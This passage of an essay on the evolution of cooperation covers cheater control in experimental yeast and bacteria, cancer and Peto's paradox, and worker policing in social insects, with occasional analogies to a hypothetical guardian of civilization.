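| Settling speed when grown alone | 1.3 times the ancestor's | 12 times the ancestor's |
| Fitness advantage during growth | About 6% | At least 24% |
| Fitness advantage during settling | 28% | About 3%, not statistically significant |

Floc yeast became much better at settling but gained almost no competitive advantage over its ancestors, because its clumps picked up ancestral cells and carried them down too. On a scale where 0 means random mixing and 1 means complete separation, floc clumps scored 0.06 and snowflakes scored 1. The snowflakes improved mainly as groups, while the floc yeast improved mainly as cells. The researchers didn't add policing to either strain, so this is good evidence that relatedness can start a transition by itself.

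### Bacteria that reproduce through their cheaters

Snowflakes reproduce by breaking, but it is less obvious how other groups began to reproduce. The biologist Paul Rainey and his colleagues have criticised Michod's model for assuming that groups can already leave offspring. Michod replies that his early groups differ only in how productive they are, and that true group reproduction arises with genes such as the one for a germ line. *Life cycles, fitness decoupling and the evolution of multicellularity* (Hammerschmidt, Rose, Rainey and colleagues, 2014) tested another possibility, in which cheaters serve as the group's first reproductive cells.

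In experiments with the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, cells grown in still broth soon run short of oxygen. Mutants that make a glue form a mat at the surface, where there is more oxygen. Cheaters then arise that live in the mat without making glue, and eventually the mat collapses. But cheaters can also swim away, and if some of their descendants mutate back to making glue, they can form a new mat.

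The researchers compared two ways of reproducing. In both, each mat began from one glue-making cell and had to stay intact for six days. In the first, which purged cheaters, a glue-making cell from the mat founded the next one. In the second, the researchers collected only the cheaters, grew them for three days, and founded the next mat with a cell of the most common glue-making type that had arisen among them. The second had 120 lines of mats, in 15 populations of eight. When a line died out, a randomly chosen survivor from the same population replaced it.

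After ten generations, mats under both regimes had become better at leaving offspring mats. Where the researchers had purged the cheaters, the mats improved because their cells had become fitter. Where the mats reproduced through cheaters, they left more offspring even though they contained fewer cells. These mats had evolved to switch more reliably between making glue and cheating, so that cheating became a stage in their life cycle, much like a germ line. In the most successful line, a mutation in a DNA-repair gene caused frequent copying errors in a run of seven identical DNA letters within a gene that controls the glue. Gaining a letter turned glue-making off, and losing it turned glue-making back on.

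In *Evolutionary dynamics of nascent multicellular lineages*, Doulcier, Remigi and colleagues (2025) grew this line for ten more generations, with and without its switch. Lines without the switch died out more often. In one treatment that started without the switch, a new one evolved through a different repair gene.

The 2014 team interpreted its result as a fall in the fitness of cells and a rise in the fitness of mats. The mats did improve, but Bourrat and colleagues, including Hammerschmidt and Rainey, now reject the comparison between cells and mats because it measures cell fitness over part of a life cycle and mat fitness over a whole one.

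That result depended on keeping the lines apart. Rose, Hammerschmidt and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-population structure and the evolutionary transition to multicellularity*, ran the cheater-based regime but pooled the cheaters from all the surviving mats in a population before the three days of growth. Each new mat still began from a single cell, but the mats did not become significantly better at leaving offspring, while the number of cells per mat rose. Competition in the mixture favoured cells that grew well, whether or not they made good mats. A bottleneck may therefore achieve little if the reproductive cells of rival groups compete directly.

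### Selection supplied from outside

All these experiments had many groups, and the researchers arranged the competition among them. *Oxygen suppression of macroscopic multicellularity* reports about 400,000 clusters in a population of ancestral snowflake yeast. It also stresses that selection for fast settling is a laboratory tool that does not copy any particular pressure in nature. With the bacteria, glass vials kept the mats separate and the researchers replaced lines that failed. Doulcier and colleagues call such conditions scaffolding, because the conditions make groups compete and reproduce before the groups have evolved their own means of doing so. They suggest that reeds in a pond could do the same in nature. Each reed would hold a separate mat, and when a mat sank, cells from another could colonise the empty reed.

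Hammerschmidt and colleagues also tried the cheater-based regime without replacing failed lines. All 120 lines were extinct by the sixth generation, whereas with replacement every population still had living lines after ten. Most of the lines died because the cheaters they needed to reproduce did not arise in time, so their extinction is not a model of a civilization destroyed by internal conflict. But replacement allowed a working line to take over from a failed one, and a single guardian over all of civilization would have no surviving rival to replace it.

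## Cancer: cheaters that no body has eliminated

Cancer develops when natural selection resumes among the cells of a body. A mutation that makes a cell divide more often, or survive when it should have died, is called a driver. The cell's descendants, called a clone, spread through the tissue. One of them may then acquire another driver and start a clone of its own, which spreads in turn. Selection among cells favours a driver regardless of its effect on the body, so the process can kill the animal on which all the cells depend.

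### Five kinds of cooperation

*Cancer across the tree of life* (Aktipis, Boddy and colleagues, 2015) describes cancer as cheating on five kinds of cooperation that a body needs.

| Kind of cooperation | In a healthy body | In a cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Restraint in dividing | Most cells divide rarely or not at all | Cells keep dividing |
| Controlled death | Damaged or surplus cells dismantle themselves | These cells survive |
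| Division of labour | Cells specialise, for example as skin or muscle | Cells lose their specialised form and function |
| Sharing of resources | Blood vessels carry oxygen and food to every tissue | Tumours attract new blood vessels and take more than their share |
| Upkeep of the surroundings | Cells maintain the mesh of proteins between them | Cells destroy the mesh and invade other tissues |

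One kind of cheating can lead to another. A crowded tumour runs short of oxygen and food, which favours cells that can move elsewhere. Aktipis and colleagues suggest that mobile cells may then be under even stronger selection to cheat, which would help explain how cancers start to spread. Selection among such cells works in the same way whether one calls them cheaters or, like Stencel and Suárez, thinks of them as escaping coercion.

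Complex multicellular life has evolved at least seven times, and Aktipis and colleagues found reports of cancer-like growths in all seven branches. In the Philippines, 39% of colonies of one kind of coral had tumours. A mutant form of the mould *Aspergillus nidulans* grows as a fast-spreading, unspecialised mass that invades neighbouring colonies. Some cacti develop broad, disorderly crests. In the alga *Volvox*, a relative of the swimming colonies that Michod studied, mutant body cells stop swimming, enlarge and turn into reproductive cells.

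The survey, however, defines cancer loosely, counting any abnormal growth in which cells multiply too much or fail to specialise. Bacteria or insects cause many of these growths on plants. Cancers that spread to distant parts of the body are almost unique to animals. Plants have rigid cell walls that hold their cells in place, and no circulation that carries cells around. Aktipis and colleagues found no reports of tumours in sponges or comb jellies, but few people have looked. The survey is good evidence that no major form of complex multicellular life fully controls its cells, but weaker evidence that all of them suffer from selection among those cells.

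### Mutant clones in healthy tissue

Cheating is much more common than cancer. *High burden and pervasive positive selection of somatic mutations* (Martincorena, Roshan and colleagues, 2015) examined 234 small samples of eyelid skin from four people aged 55 to 73. The skin looked normal, and surgeons had removed it only because the eyelids drooped. The researchers sequenced 74 genes involved in cancer and compared mutations that change a protein with mutations that don't. Without selection, the two types should occur in a predictable ratio. A large excess of protein-changing mutations in a gene means cells with those mutations have outgrown their neighbours.

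Six of the genes had such an excess. Between 18% and 32% of the cells carried a driver mutation, and each square centimetre of skin contained about 140 such mutations.

Eyelids might have been a special case, because they get a lot of sun, which causes mutations. So in *Somatic mutant clones colonize the human esophagus with age* (2018), Martincorena, Fowler and colleagues examined 844 samples of normal oesophagus from nine organ donors aged 20 to 75. The cells had about a tenth as many mutations as sun-exposed skin, but driver mutations were even more common. Many were in *NOTCH1*, a gene that helps determine when cells stop dividing and specialise. Cells with *NOTCH1* mutations covered 1% to 6% of the oesophagus in the three donors under 40, and roughly 30% to 80% in five of the six older donors.

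*Somatic mutation and selection at population scale* (Lawson, Abascal and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of this kind, used cheek swabs from 1,042 people. It found about 62,000 driver mutations. In older people, 10% to 20% of the cells carried at least one.

Few of these clones become cancers, partly because a cancer usually needs several drivers. In the eyelid study, normal cells had an average of 0.27 drivers each, compared with 2.7 per tumour, estimated by the same method, in the most similar type of skin cancer. Another reason is that most clones soon stop expanding. The average clone with a *NOTCH1* mutation covered 0.23 square millimetres of skin, not much more than the 0.15 covered by clones whose mutations made no difference. Martincorena and colleagues infer that mutant clones grow fast at first and then slow down, possibly because the surrounding cells crowd them.

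A clone can even take over a whole tissue without destroying it. *Cell competition* describes mice in which researchers blocked Notch signalling, which *NOTCH1* mutations disrupt, in some cells of the oesophagus. The altered cells eventually replaced all the normal ones. But a year or more later the mice were healthy and had no oesophageal tumours, and the tissue was again producing cells as fast as it lost them.

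Some mutant clones may protect the body by displacing worse ones. *NOTCH1* mutations occur in only about 10% of cancers of the type that usually develops from this tissue, so they are less common in the cancers than in the normal oesophagus of most older people. By contrast, *TP53* mutations affected 5% to 10% of the normal cells in the nine donors but occur in more than 90% of the cancers. *TP53* makes p53, a protein that stops damaged cells from dividing or triggers their death. In *Simulations reveal that different responses to cell crowding determine the expansion*, clones with blocked Notch signalling always ended up excluding clones with mutant p53.

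Experiments also provide evidence that this kind of competition removes tumours. *Mutant clones in normal epithelium outcompete and eliminate emerging tumours* followed microscopic tumours in the oesophagus of mice. Most soon disappeared because mutant clones in the surrounding normal tissue pushed them out. The tumour cells were not dying or dividing more slowly, and the immune system was not attacking them. More tumours disappeared when the researchers added highly competitive clones, and fewer did when they used a drug to reduce competition.

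This protection may not extend to every tissue. Lawson and colleagues found *NOTCH1* mutations in about 10% of cheek cells in people aged 65 to 85 and in 16% of head and neck cancers. This suggests that in the mouth, cells with these mutations are about as likely as normal cells to turn cancerous.

Still, the results give reason to doubt that a guardian should try to eliminate every cheater. A fairly harmless cheater may occupy space that a dangerous one would otherwise take. Removing all of them could also do a lot of damage. Martincorena and colleagues point out that a drug killing every cell with an inactivated *NOTCH1* gene might treat 60% of cancers of the type they compared with normal skin, but would also destroy a considerable amount of healthy skin.

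### Peto's paradox

If any cell can start a cancer, animals with more cells should get more cancer, and so should animals that live longer. This is true within some species. Taller people have higher rates of cancer than shorter people, and large breeds of dog die of it more often than small ones. But in the 1970s the epidemiologist Richard Peto pointed out that the pattern does not seem to hold between species. People have about 1,000 times as many cells as mice and live about 30 times as long, yet they do not get vastly more cancer.

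Lynch (2025), in *Peto’s paradox revisited (revisited, revisited, revisited, and revisited yet again)*, gives a simple formula for the expected risk:

*K* ≈ *Dt*⁶

Here *K* is the risk of cancer, *D* is the maximum size of the species and *t* is its maximum lifespan. The sixth power reflects how steeply the risk of many human cancers rises with age, which it does because most of them require five or six mutations. Doubling an animal's size doubles the expected risk, but doubling its lifespan multiplies the risk by 64.

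Lynch applies the formula to elephants and their closest living relatives, the rock hyraxes, which weigh under 4 kilograms. An elephant weighs about 1,300 times as much as a hyrax and lives about three times as long, so the formula predicts that its cancer risk should be about 1.4 million times higher. (Lynch's own total is ten times larger, apparently because of an arithmetic error.) But cancer prevalence is about 4.5% in both animals.

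Lynch compares five surveys of whether larger species get more cancer. The surveys rely mainly on post-mortem examinations of zoo animals. Abegglen and colleagues published the first in 2015. Vincze, Colchero and colleagues (2021), in *Cancer risk across mammals*, used a much larger database of 110,148 animals, although only about a tenth of them had post-mortem records. According to *Cancer hygiene hypothesis*, that database counts cancer only when a pathologist thought it had contributed to the animal's death. Bulls and colleagues (2024) and *Cancer Prevalence Across Vertebrates* added birds, reptiles and amphibians. Butler, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for Peto’s paradox in terrestrial vertebrates*, then reanalysed existing data with a new method.

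| Survey | Post-mortem records | Species | Do larger species have more cancer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abegglen and colleagues | 832 | 36 mammals | No |
| Vincze and colleagues | 11,148 | 191 mammals | No |
| Bulls and colleagues | 9,631 | 1,060 vertebrates | Only among amphibians |
| *Cancer Prevalence Across Vertebrates* | 16,049 | 292 vertebrates | No, but yes among mammals with the method of Bulls and colleagues |
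| Butler and colleagues | From an earlier survey | 263 vertebrates | Yes, in all four groups studied |

The surveys disagree partly because the statistics are difficult. Related species are not independent evidence, since they may have inherited the same defences from a common ancestor. Most species also have few post-mortem records, with few or no cancers among them, so estimates of the percentage with cancer are unreliable. Butler and colleagues avoided percentages by modelling the number of cancers and allowing for the number of animals examined. They concluded that larger species do get more cancer and that the paradox is false.

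Compton, Vincze and colleagues (2025) reply in *Paradoxical indeed* that Peto's puzzle was why large, long-lived animals don't have orders of magnitude more cancer, not whether the correlation between size and cancer is exactly zero. They argue that a modest increase with size leaves this unexplained. Simons (2025) makes the same point in *Peto's paradox's relevance is off the scale*, and it seems right. Lifespan should also matter much more than size, but Butler and colleagues found no significant effect of lifespan in the species for which they had data.

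Both sides agree that many large animals have evolved better defences. Butler and colleagues found that birds and mammals whose ancestors changed size quickly had less cancer than others of the same size. They estimate that this history reduces the expected prevalence of malignant tumours in Asian elephants by 56%, to about the level expected in an animal a tenth of the size, such as a tiger. Compton and colleagues object that the measure treats rapid shrinking the same as rapid growth, which makes the result hard to interpret. They also note that elephants often get tumours. In two studies, about 41% of Asian elephants had a tumour, though estimates for malignant tumours range from 0.4% to 14.6%.

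### How large and long-lived animals suppress cancer

An elephant has 19 extra copies of *TP53*, according to *Divergent evolution of hepatocellular carcinoma genomes in chimpanzees and humans*, and its cells respond unusually strongly to damaged DNA. The bowhead whale, which can live for more than 200 years, relies on a different defence. Paniagua and Joyce (2026), in *Insights into a long life without cancer*, attribute much of its resistance to cancer to an exceptional ability to maintain and repair DNA, which prevents cheaters from arising.

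Slower mutation may be a common solution. *From mice to humans* compares colon cells from 16 mammal species. Cells in long-lived species accumulated far fewer mutations per year, so totals at the end of life were similar across species. *A Test of the Adaptive Lag Hypothesis* reports that these totals vary only threefold across mammals, compared with 40,000-fold for body mass.

Small animals can evolve strong defences too. The cells of naked mole rats stop dividing unusually quickly when they touch one another. By 2015, pathologists had examined more than 380 laboratory animals without finding a malignant tumour, although they have since reported a few. The cells of blind mole rats release a signal that kills neighbouring cells.

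These examples suggest that policing can keep pace with the size of a whole, but has to evolve many times and in many ways. *Indirect genomic effects shape cancer risk across species* (Butler, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2026) compared 109 species of birds and mammals and found 3,206 genes in which natural selection was associated with changes in how common tumours are. More than 80% of those genes were associated with fewer tumours. Breeders have produced very large dogs in a short time, and one explanation for these dogs' high rates of cancer is that tumour suppression has not kept pace with their size.

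### Why selection tolerates cancer

Evolution can greatly reduce the risk of cancer but has not eliminated it, partly because the defences have drawbacks. *Towards a more robust comparative oncology* points out that they use energy and interfere with other vital functions. The best-known example is the mice with overactive p53 that Tyner and colleagues described in 2002. These mice had far fewer tumours than normal mice, but their bones thinned, their organs shrank and they died younger. A likely reason is that p53 also restrained the healthy cells that renew the body's tissues.

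The harm from policing seems to depend on how well the body controls it. Also in 2002, García-Cao and colleagues reported that mice with extra copies of the normal p53 gene, including the DNA that switches it on and off, resisted cancer and aged normally. More policing need not harm a body if it occurs only in response to damage. But even well-controlled policing has the diminishing benefits that West and colleagues described.

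The benefit of preventing cancer is especially small late in life. Selection against early cancers is very strong because an animal killed before it breeds leaves no offspring, whereas one killed in old age would have had few or no more. Most wild animals also die of something else first. Suppose that predators, cold and hunger leave only 10 of every 1,000 mice alive at the age of two, and that a gene prevents all cancer after that age but reduces every mouse's offspring by 1%. Across the 1,000 mice, that reduction equals the lifetime offspring of ten average mice. The gene can save only some of the offspring that the ten survivors have yet to produce. Selection will therefore tend to remove it, even if every old mouse would otherwise die of cancer.

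Mole rats fit this explanation. They face relatively few predators, and a naked mole rat queen's fertility does not decline with age. Aktipis and colleagues argue that these conditions favour longer lives and better maintenance of the body. Evolution has produced bodies that last long enough to leave descendants to replace them. A guardian meant to protect civilization indefinitely could not rely on defences that fade with age.

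### Cancers that outlive their hosts

An ordinary cancer dies with the body it grows in, so each new cancer has to start from normal cells. The species survives because other bodies remain, but if a single worldwide whole died, there would be no others left.

A few cancers have escaped this limit by spreading from one animal to another as living cells. *Approaches and methods to study wildlife cancer* counts fourteen: one in dogs, two in Tasmanian devils and eleven in clams and related shellfish. *Centuries of genome instability and evolution in soft-shell clam* describes such cancers as single-celled organisms that reproduce asexually. Their ancestors were parts of an animal, but they now reproduce independently of it and live as parasites in other animals, which resembles a major transition in reverse.

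The dog cancer spreads mainly through sex. According to *Transcriptomics of mussel transmissible cancer MtrBTN2 suggests accumulation of multiple cancer traits*, it probably arose more than 4,000 years ago, so its cells have outlived the first dog that had it by thousands of years. The clam cancers resemble leukaemia and seem to spread through seawater, where their cells can survive for days or weeks. *Mitochondrial genome sequencing of marine leukaemias reveals cancer contagion between clam species* reports that one of them has spread from one clam species to another.

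Tasmanian devils have two transmissible cancers, which they spread by biting one another on the face. The older one arose in a single female more than 25 years ago and has since reached over 90% of Tasmania, according to *Tyrosine kinase targeting uncovers oncogenic pathway plasticity in Tasmanian devil transmissible cancers*. In the worst-affected areas, devil populations have fallen by as much as 80%.

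An animal's immune system normally rejects cells from another animal, so a cancer needs more than contact to spread like this. *Gene expression in soft-shell clam (Mya arenaria) transmissible cancer reveals survival mechanisms* mentions the hypothesis that the devils, and the small group of dogs in which the dog cancer began, had too little genetic diversity to recognise the first cancer cells as foreign. The cancers then evolved other ways to evade the immune system. If the hypothesis is correct, having many bodies protects a species less well when those bodies are genetically very similar.

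## Insect colonies: workers that police one another

The workers in a honeybee colony are much less alike genetically than the cells of a body, and any of them can try to reproduce. In bees, wasps and ants, fertilised eggs develop into females and unfertilised eggs into males. Honeybee workers cannot mate, but they can lay unfertilised eggs. Workers that lay eggs usually do little useful work, so they gain at the expense of the colony. Other workers find and eat most of these eggs.

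### Why workers eat one another's eggs

On Frank's scale, a worker's relatedness to a male is in effect the chance that she shares any one of his genes through recent common descent. Her own son gets all his genes from her, so her relatedness to him is 1. A son of the queen has one of the queen's two copies of each gene. The worker also inherited one of the two, and half the time it is the same one, so her relatedness to the queen's son is 1/2.

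For another worker's son, the sum has two parts. Half of his genes came from the queen, through his mother, and the worker shares each of these with a chance of 1/2. That contributes 1/4. The other half came from his mother's father. A male has only one copy of each gene and passes it to all his daughters, so the worker shares these genes if she has the same father as the male's mother. If *n* males fathered equal numbers of the workers, the chance of this is 1/*n*, which contributes 1/(2*n*). The worker's relatedness to the male is therefore

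1/4 + 1/(2*n*)

| Fathers (*n*) | Relatedness to the queen's sons | Relatedness to other workers' sons | Does policing pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | No |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | It makes no difference |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.3 | Yes |

If each worker's son takes the place of one of the queen's, selection favours policing when *n*, the number of males the queen mates with, is greater than 2. This is true even if policing doesn't increase the number of offspring the colony produces. In Frank's general model, by contrast, policing spreads because it protects the group's output. Honeybee queens mate with ten or more males, so a worker gains genetically when brothers replace other workers' sons. She would gain even more from sons of her own. Selection therefore favours workers that eat other workers' eggs, but also workers that can lay eggs and evade policing.

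### How well policing works

Ratnieks and Visscher (1989), in *Worker policing in the honeybee*, tested whether workers treat male eggs laid by other workers differently from male eggs laid by queens. They put both kinds into colonies that had a queen. After 24 hours, 9 of 1,340 worker-laid eggs (0.7%) and 661 of 1,461 queen-laid eggs (45%) remained, according to the figures tabulated by Wenseleers and Ratnieks (2006) in *Enforced altruism in insect societies*.

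Moving the eggs with forceps, mostly into unrelated colonies, probably caused much of the loss of half the queen's eggs. Losses that high would make policing very wasteful. *Killing and replacing queen-laid eggs* reports that when nobody had moved the eggs, workers mistakenly removed 9.6% of the queen's eggs in cells for males and 4.1% of those in cells for workers over two days. The queen soon replaced most of them.

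Very few of the sons of honeybee workers survive to adulthood. In the data that Wenseleers and Ratnieks collected, workers laid about 7% of the male eggs but were the mothers of only 37 of 28,980 adult males, or 0.13%. Few workers try to lay eggs. Only 0.07% of the workers that researchers dissected had active ovaries.

Kinship alone cannot explain such restraint. Ratnieks and Wenseleers (2008), in *Altruism in insect societies and beyond*, calculate how many workers should lay if none policed. Suppose that *e* workers lay eggs and *w* work, and that most males are workers' sons. A worker that switches to laying becomes the mother of about 1/*e* of the males. Her relatedness to these males rises from *r* to 1, where *r* is the relatedness among workers, which is also 1/4 + 1/(2*n*). But the colony loses about 1/*w* of its output of young queens and males, and she is related by *r* to both.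 The gain and the loss balance when

(1 − *r*)/*e* = 2*r*/*w*

The proportion of workers that lay is then (1 − *r*)/(1 + *r*). This is 14% if the queen has mated once, 33% if she has mated twice and 54% if she has mated ten times. In honeybee colonies that have lost their queen, policing stops and the proportion of workers with active ovaries reaches about 36%, which is well below 54% but about 500 times the proportion in colonies with a queen.

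A worker whose egg is eaten can lay another, but egg-eating makes laying less likely to produce offspring, so over many generations selection reduces the number of workers that try. Policing can thus deter laying without any bee fearing punishment. In some ants, workers also attack egg-layers directly, which can make the egg-layers' ovaries shrink.

If policing causes restraint, fewer workers should lay eggs in species that police more effectively. Wenseleers and Ratnieks tested this in the honeybee and nine species of wasp. They measured how effective policing was by how much less likely worker-laid eggs were to survive than queen-laid eggs. The table shows six of the ten species.

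| Species | Relatedness among workers | Effectiveness of policing | Workers with active ovaries, queen present | Workers with active ovaries, no queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper wasp *Polistes chinensis* | 0.75 | 41% | 32% | 26% |
| Red wasp *Vespula rufa* | 0.58 | 72% | 9% | 20% |
| Tree wasp *Dolichovespula sylvestris* | 0.68 | 92% | 9% | 14% |
| European hornet *Vespa crabro* | 0.68 | 98% | 3% | 12% |
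| Common wasp *Vespula vulgaris* | 0.51 | 100% | 1% | 30% |
| Honeybee *Apis mellifera* | 0.30 | 98% | 0.07% | 36% |

Effective policing and egg-laying had a very strong negative correlation (−0.94), which held when the researchers allowed for shared ancestry. Without a queen, fewer workers laid eggs in species whose workers were more closely related, as expected from kinship. With a queen, the relationship was reversed, apparently because policing was more effective where relatedness was lower. Ten species is a small sample, and a correlation can't prove that policing came first, but the rise in laying when policing stops also suggests that it did.

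Workers also control which females can become queens. Ratnieks and Wenseleers calculate that about 56% of female honeybee larvae would become queens if larvae controlled their own development. Only about 0.01% do, because the adult workers give most larvae too little food to become queens. In *Melipona* bees, queens and workers are the same size and grow up in identical sealed cells, so the workers can't control larvae by limiting their food. Up to 20% of the females become queens, which matches the prediction for a colony whose queen has mated once, and the workers kill the excess. Controlling a resource that every cheater needs can evidently save a colony from having to punish cheaters afterwards.

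### Rival explanations

Workers may instead refrain from laying eggs because of chemical signals from the queen and her brood. Such signals do affect honeybee workers, but they disappear along with policing when a colony loses its queen and brood, so studying queenless colonies cannot fully separate the two explanations. The signals explain how workers refrain, but not why selection favours workers that respond to them. Selection may favour responding because other workers would eat their eggs anyway. In a later paper, Visscher argues that policing drove the evolution of restraint in honeybees, because a worker's laying probably harms the colony little compared with what she could gain.

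Ratnieks and Wenseleers reject the idea that workers eat worker-laid eggs simply because many of those eggs would never hatch. Honeybee workers leave dead queen-laid eggs alone, and colonies without a queen usually rear many workers' sons.

The harm that laying workers do to the colony is a more serious alternative to relatedness as an explanation for policing. These workers spend time fighting and tending their ovaries instead of foraging or feeding larvae. The relatedness calculation can include this harm. When all the workers have the same father, a worker's relatedness is 0.75 to another worker's son and 0.5 to the queen's son. Selection still favors policing in this case if the colony loses more than 1.5 of the queen's sons for each worker's son it raises.

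Hammond and Keller (2004), in *Conflict over Male Parentage in Social Insects*, compared 50 species of ants, bees and wasps and found that relatedness did not predict which females produced the males. In 43 of the species, workers were more closely related to other workers' sons than to the queen's, yet in 30 of these, workers produced less than 10% of the males. Hammond and Keller conclude that colony efficiency is an important reason for policing.

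Ratnieks and Wenseleers reply by comparing 90 species. On average, workers produced 0.14% of the males in species where they were more closely related to the queen's sons, and 14% in species where they were more closely related to other workers' sons. This hundredfold difference is good evidence that relatedness matters. But 14% is low for species in which relatedness gives workers no reason to police. It is low partly because queens also eat workers' eggs, since a queen is always more closely related to her sons than to her grandsons. Efficiency probably explains part of the rest. In the hornet, for example, the workers do the policing, even though they are more closely related to other workers' sons than to the queen's.

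Individual species support both sides. In *A Test of Worker Policing Theory in an Advanced Eusocial Wasp* (2005), Wenseleers, Badcock and colleagues found that red wasp queens mate with few males, that workers police less than in related species, and that many males are workers' sons, all as the relatedness sum predicts. *Workers dominate male production in the neotropical bumblebee Bombus wilmattae* reports that workers produce most of the males in this species, whose relatives typically have queens that mate once.

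Policing is harder to explain in the carpenter ant *Camponotus floridanus*. *Mechanisms of social regulation change across colony development in an ant* reports that workers eat worker-laid eggs in large colonies but not in young ones. Relatedness stays the same as a colony grows, so it cannot explain the change. Efficiency does not easily explain it either, because a laying worker does the most harm when the colony is small. *Innate and learned components of egg recognition in the ant Camponotus floridanus* suggests that workers may destroy any egg that smells unfamiliar. If so, the apparent policing in this ant may be a way of recognising the colony's own eggs.

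Lifetime monogamy helps explain how insect societies began because, as West and colleagues argued, helping evolves most easily when the helper is as closely related to its siblings as to its own offspring. *Monogamy promotes altruistic sterility in insect societies* describes a strong association between monogamy and helping siblings in insects, birds and mammals. Ratnieks and Wenseleers find little evidence that coercion helped to start insect societies. On this account, queens with many mates came later, and as workers became less closely related, policing became more valuable because it could hold a colony together when kinship no longer could.

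### Cheaters that pass as queens

Policing works only if workers can recognise a worker's egg, apparently by its smell. In rare lineages of "anarchist" honeybees, workers lay eggs that survive even though the colony has a queen. *Reproduction and signals regulating worker policing under identical hormonal control* explains that these workers make more of a queen pheromone in their jaw glands. Their eggs also have high levels of chemicals called esters, which resemble those from a gland in the queen's abdomen. These changes presumably help the workers pass as queens and their eggs pass as queen-laid.

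This kind of forgery may be harder in the common wasp, where a single hormone influences both a worker's fertility and the queen-like signals on her eggs. A worker whose eggs smelled more like a queen's might also smell fertile, which could provoke other workers. But selection could eventually separate the two traits, so the link does not guarantee that workers can't cheat.

Cape honeybee workers (*Apis mellifera capensis*), from the southern coast of South Africa, can do much more damage. They can produce nearly clonal daughters without mating. Some enter colonies of a neighbouring subspecies, *A. m. scutellata*, and lay eggs there. They mimic the chemicals from several of the queen's glands, so their hosts treat them as queens. *Identification of Multiple Loci Associated with Social Parasitism in Honeybees* reports that the invaders don't forage, the host queen eventually disappears, and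 the colony dwindles and dies. By then the invaders' offspring can move on to other nests.

Cape workers have invaded *scutellata* colonies on a large scale since 1990, destroying thousands a year. According to *Increased response to sequential infections of honeybee, Apis mellifera scutellata, colonies*, all the parasitic workers in the *scutellata* range descend from a single worker. Their lineage has spread over about 275,000 square kilometres. Like the transmissible cancers of dogs and Tasmanian devils, it survives the death of each colony it enters, so the harm it does restrains it only if it runs out of new hosts.

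Other cheaters avoid the police instead of deceiving them. Workers of two Asian honeybee species lay eggs in colonies that have lost their queen, where policing has stopped. *Rebel honeybee workers have a tendency to become intraspecific reproductive parasites* describes western honeybee workers that have unusually high reproductive potential and tend to drift into other colonies. Some bumblebee workers kill the queen that eats their eggs.

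The layout of a nest may also help workers escape policing. Queens of the red honey ant have nearly three mates on average, so relatedness predicts that workers should not produce males. But in one colony studied, workers produced 12 of the 18 males. *Sociogenetic Organization of the Red Honey Ant (Melophorus bagoti)* suggests that workers escape policing because they are scattered through many small chambers, although an ageing queen could also explain the result.

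### Who polices the police?

Some workers that police others also lay eggs themselves. Wenseleers, Tofilski and Ratnieks (2005), in *Queen and worker policing in the tree wasp Dolichovespula sylvestris*, filmed eight colonies for 16 hours each. Workers laid about half of the male eggs. Within 16 hours, 91% of the worker-laid eggs had disappeared, compared with 4% of the queen's. On average, the queen and the workers each did about half of the policing. Both also attacked workers that were trying to lay. In 299 attempts, other workers drove the layer away 43 times and the queen did so 19 times.

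Five of the workers that attacked an egg-laying worker had just laid eggs themselves. Tree wasp queens usually mate only once, so these workers would not gain in relatedness by replacing other workers' sons with the queen's. But vacant cells are scarce, and a worker that eats an egg or drives away a rival can use the cell for her own egg. Wenseleers and colleagues suggested calling this "corrupt worker policing", after officials who abuse their authority. Five cases are not enough to show that private gain is the main motive. Still, only about 10% of adult males in this species are workers' sons, so policing can suppress most cheating even when the workers' motives are mixed.

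The tree wasp queen is the closest these colonies come to a central guardian, but her colonies had only 37 to 184 workers. Wenseleers and colleagues note that biologists had found policing by queens only in species with small colonies. A honeybee colony can have 50,000 workers, and a single queen could not inspect every cell, so the workers do it themselves. Size need not limit a guardian with cameras and computers in the same way, but insects provide no example of one enforcer controlling a very large society.

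Francisco Úbeda and Edgar Duéñez-Guzmán published a model in 2011 in which corruption keeps the police working. According to *Researcher finds power and corruption may be good for society* (2010), a summary from the University of Tennessee, enforcement burdens those who do it, so they need some reward. In the model, they get it by cheating and facing lighter penalties than others do.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that cheating gains a member 3 units, enforcement uses up 1, and the penalty for cheating is 5 for ordinary members but only 1 for enforcers. An ordinary member who cheats loses 2 units overall, so most cooperate. An enforcer loses 1 unit if it is honest but gains 1 if it also cheats. Corrupt enforcers can therefore persist, and the threat of punishment by them deters other members from cheating. If they have too much power, however, corruption spreads until cooperation breaks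 down.

*Hypocrisy and Corruption* describes a similar model, in which large differences in power let a selfish minority keep everyone else altruistic. When power is more equal, the members as a group maintain altruism.

A small change to the 2011 model makes corruption unnecessary. In *Evolving Righteousness in a Corrupt World*, Duéñez-Guzmán and Sadedin (2012) added a small reward from cooperators to enforcers, such as slightly higher status. Honest enforcement could then be stable if penalties for both ordinary cheaters and corrupt enforcers were severe enough. Members of the honest society were also better off than those of a corrupt one. Some ants seem to have honest police. In one *Diacamma* species, workers with inactive ovaries attack newcomers whose ovaries have developed.

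But in the model, honest enforcement did not evolve directly from a population in which nearly everyone cooperated and nobody punished. Such a population ended up with either universal cheating or corrupt enforcement. Corrupt enforcement could become honest only if the penalties became harsher and more equal. The model also has many enforcers who can punish one another, whereas a single guardian would have no other enforcer to punish it.

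## What bodies and colonies lose in adaptability, and the competition they keep

Policing in a honeybee colony and a separate germ line in an animal both restrict reproduction to a small minority of the parts. Natural selection then acts on far fewer reproducing units than when the parts lived alone. A colony or a large body also takes longer to reproduce than a solitary insect or a single cell. Both changes tend to slow adaptation.

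### Few breeders among many workers

If a million termites live in 1,000 colonies, each with one king and one queen, only 2,000 of them breed. Their effective population size is therefore about 2,000, meaning that chance changes their gene frequencies about as fast as it would in an idealised population of that size. For the same reason, *Bumble bees exhibit body size clines across an urban gradient* measures the effective population size of bumblebees by counting colonies, not workers.

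When the effective population size is small, chance can overwhelm selection. As a rule of thumb, selection acts on a mutation only if it changes fitness by more than one divided by the effective population size. With a million breeders the threshold is 0.0001%, so selection will almost certainly remove a mutation that reduces fitness by 0.01%. In the termites the threshold is 0.05%, so whether that mutation spreads is mostly luck, and so is whether a mutation that raises fitness by 0.01% spreads. *Early-season helping yields increasing returns to scale at the onset of eusociality* cites effective population sizes of around 100 in some social bees, wasps and ants, which would put the threshold at 1%. Fewer breeders also produce fewer new mutations in each generation, including useful ones.

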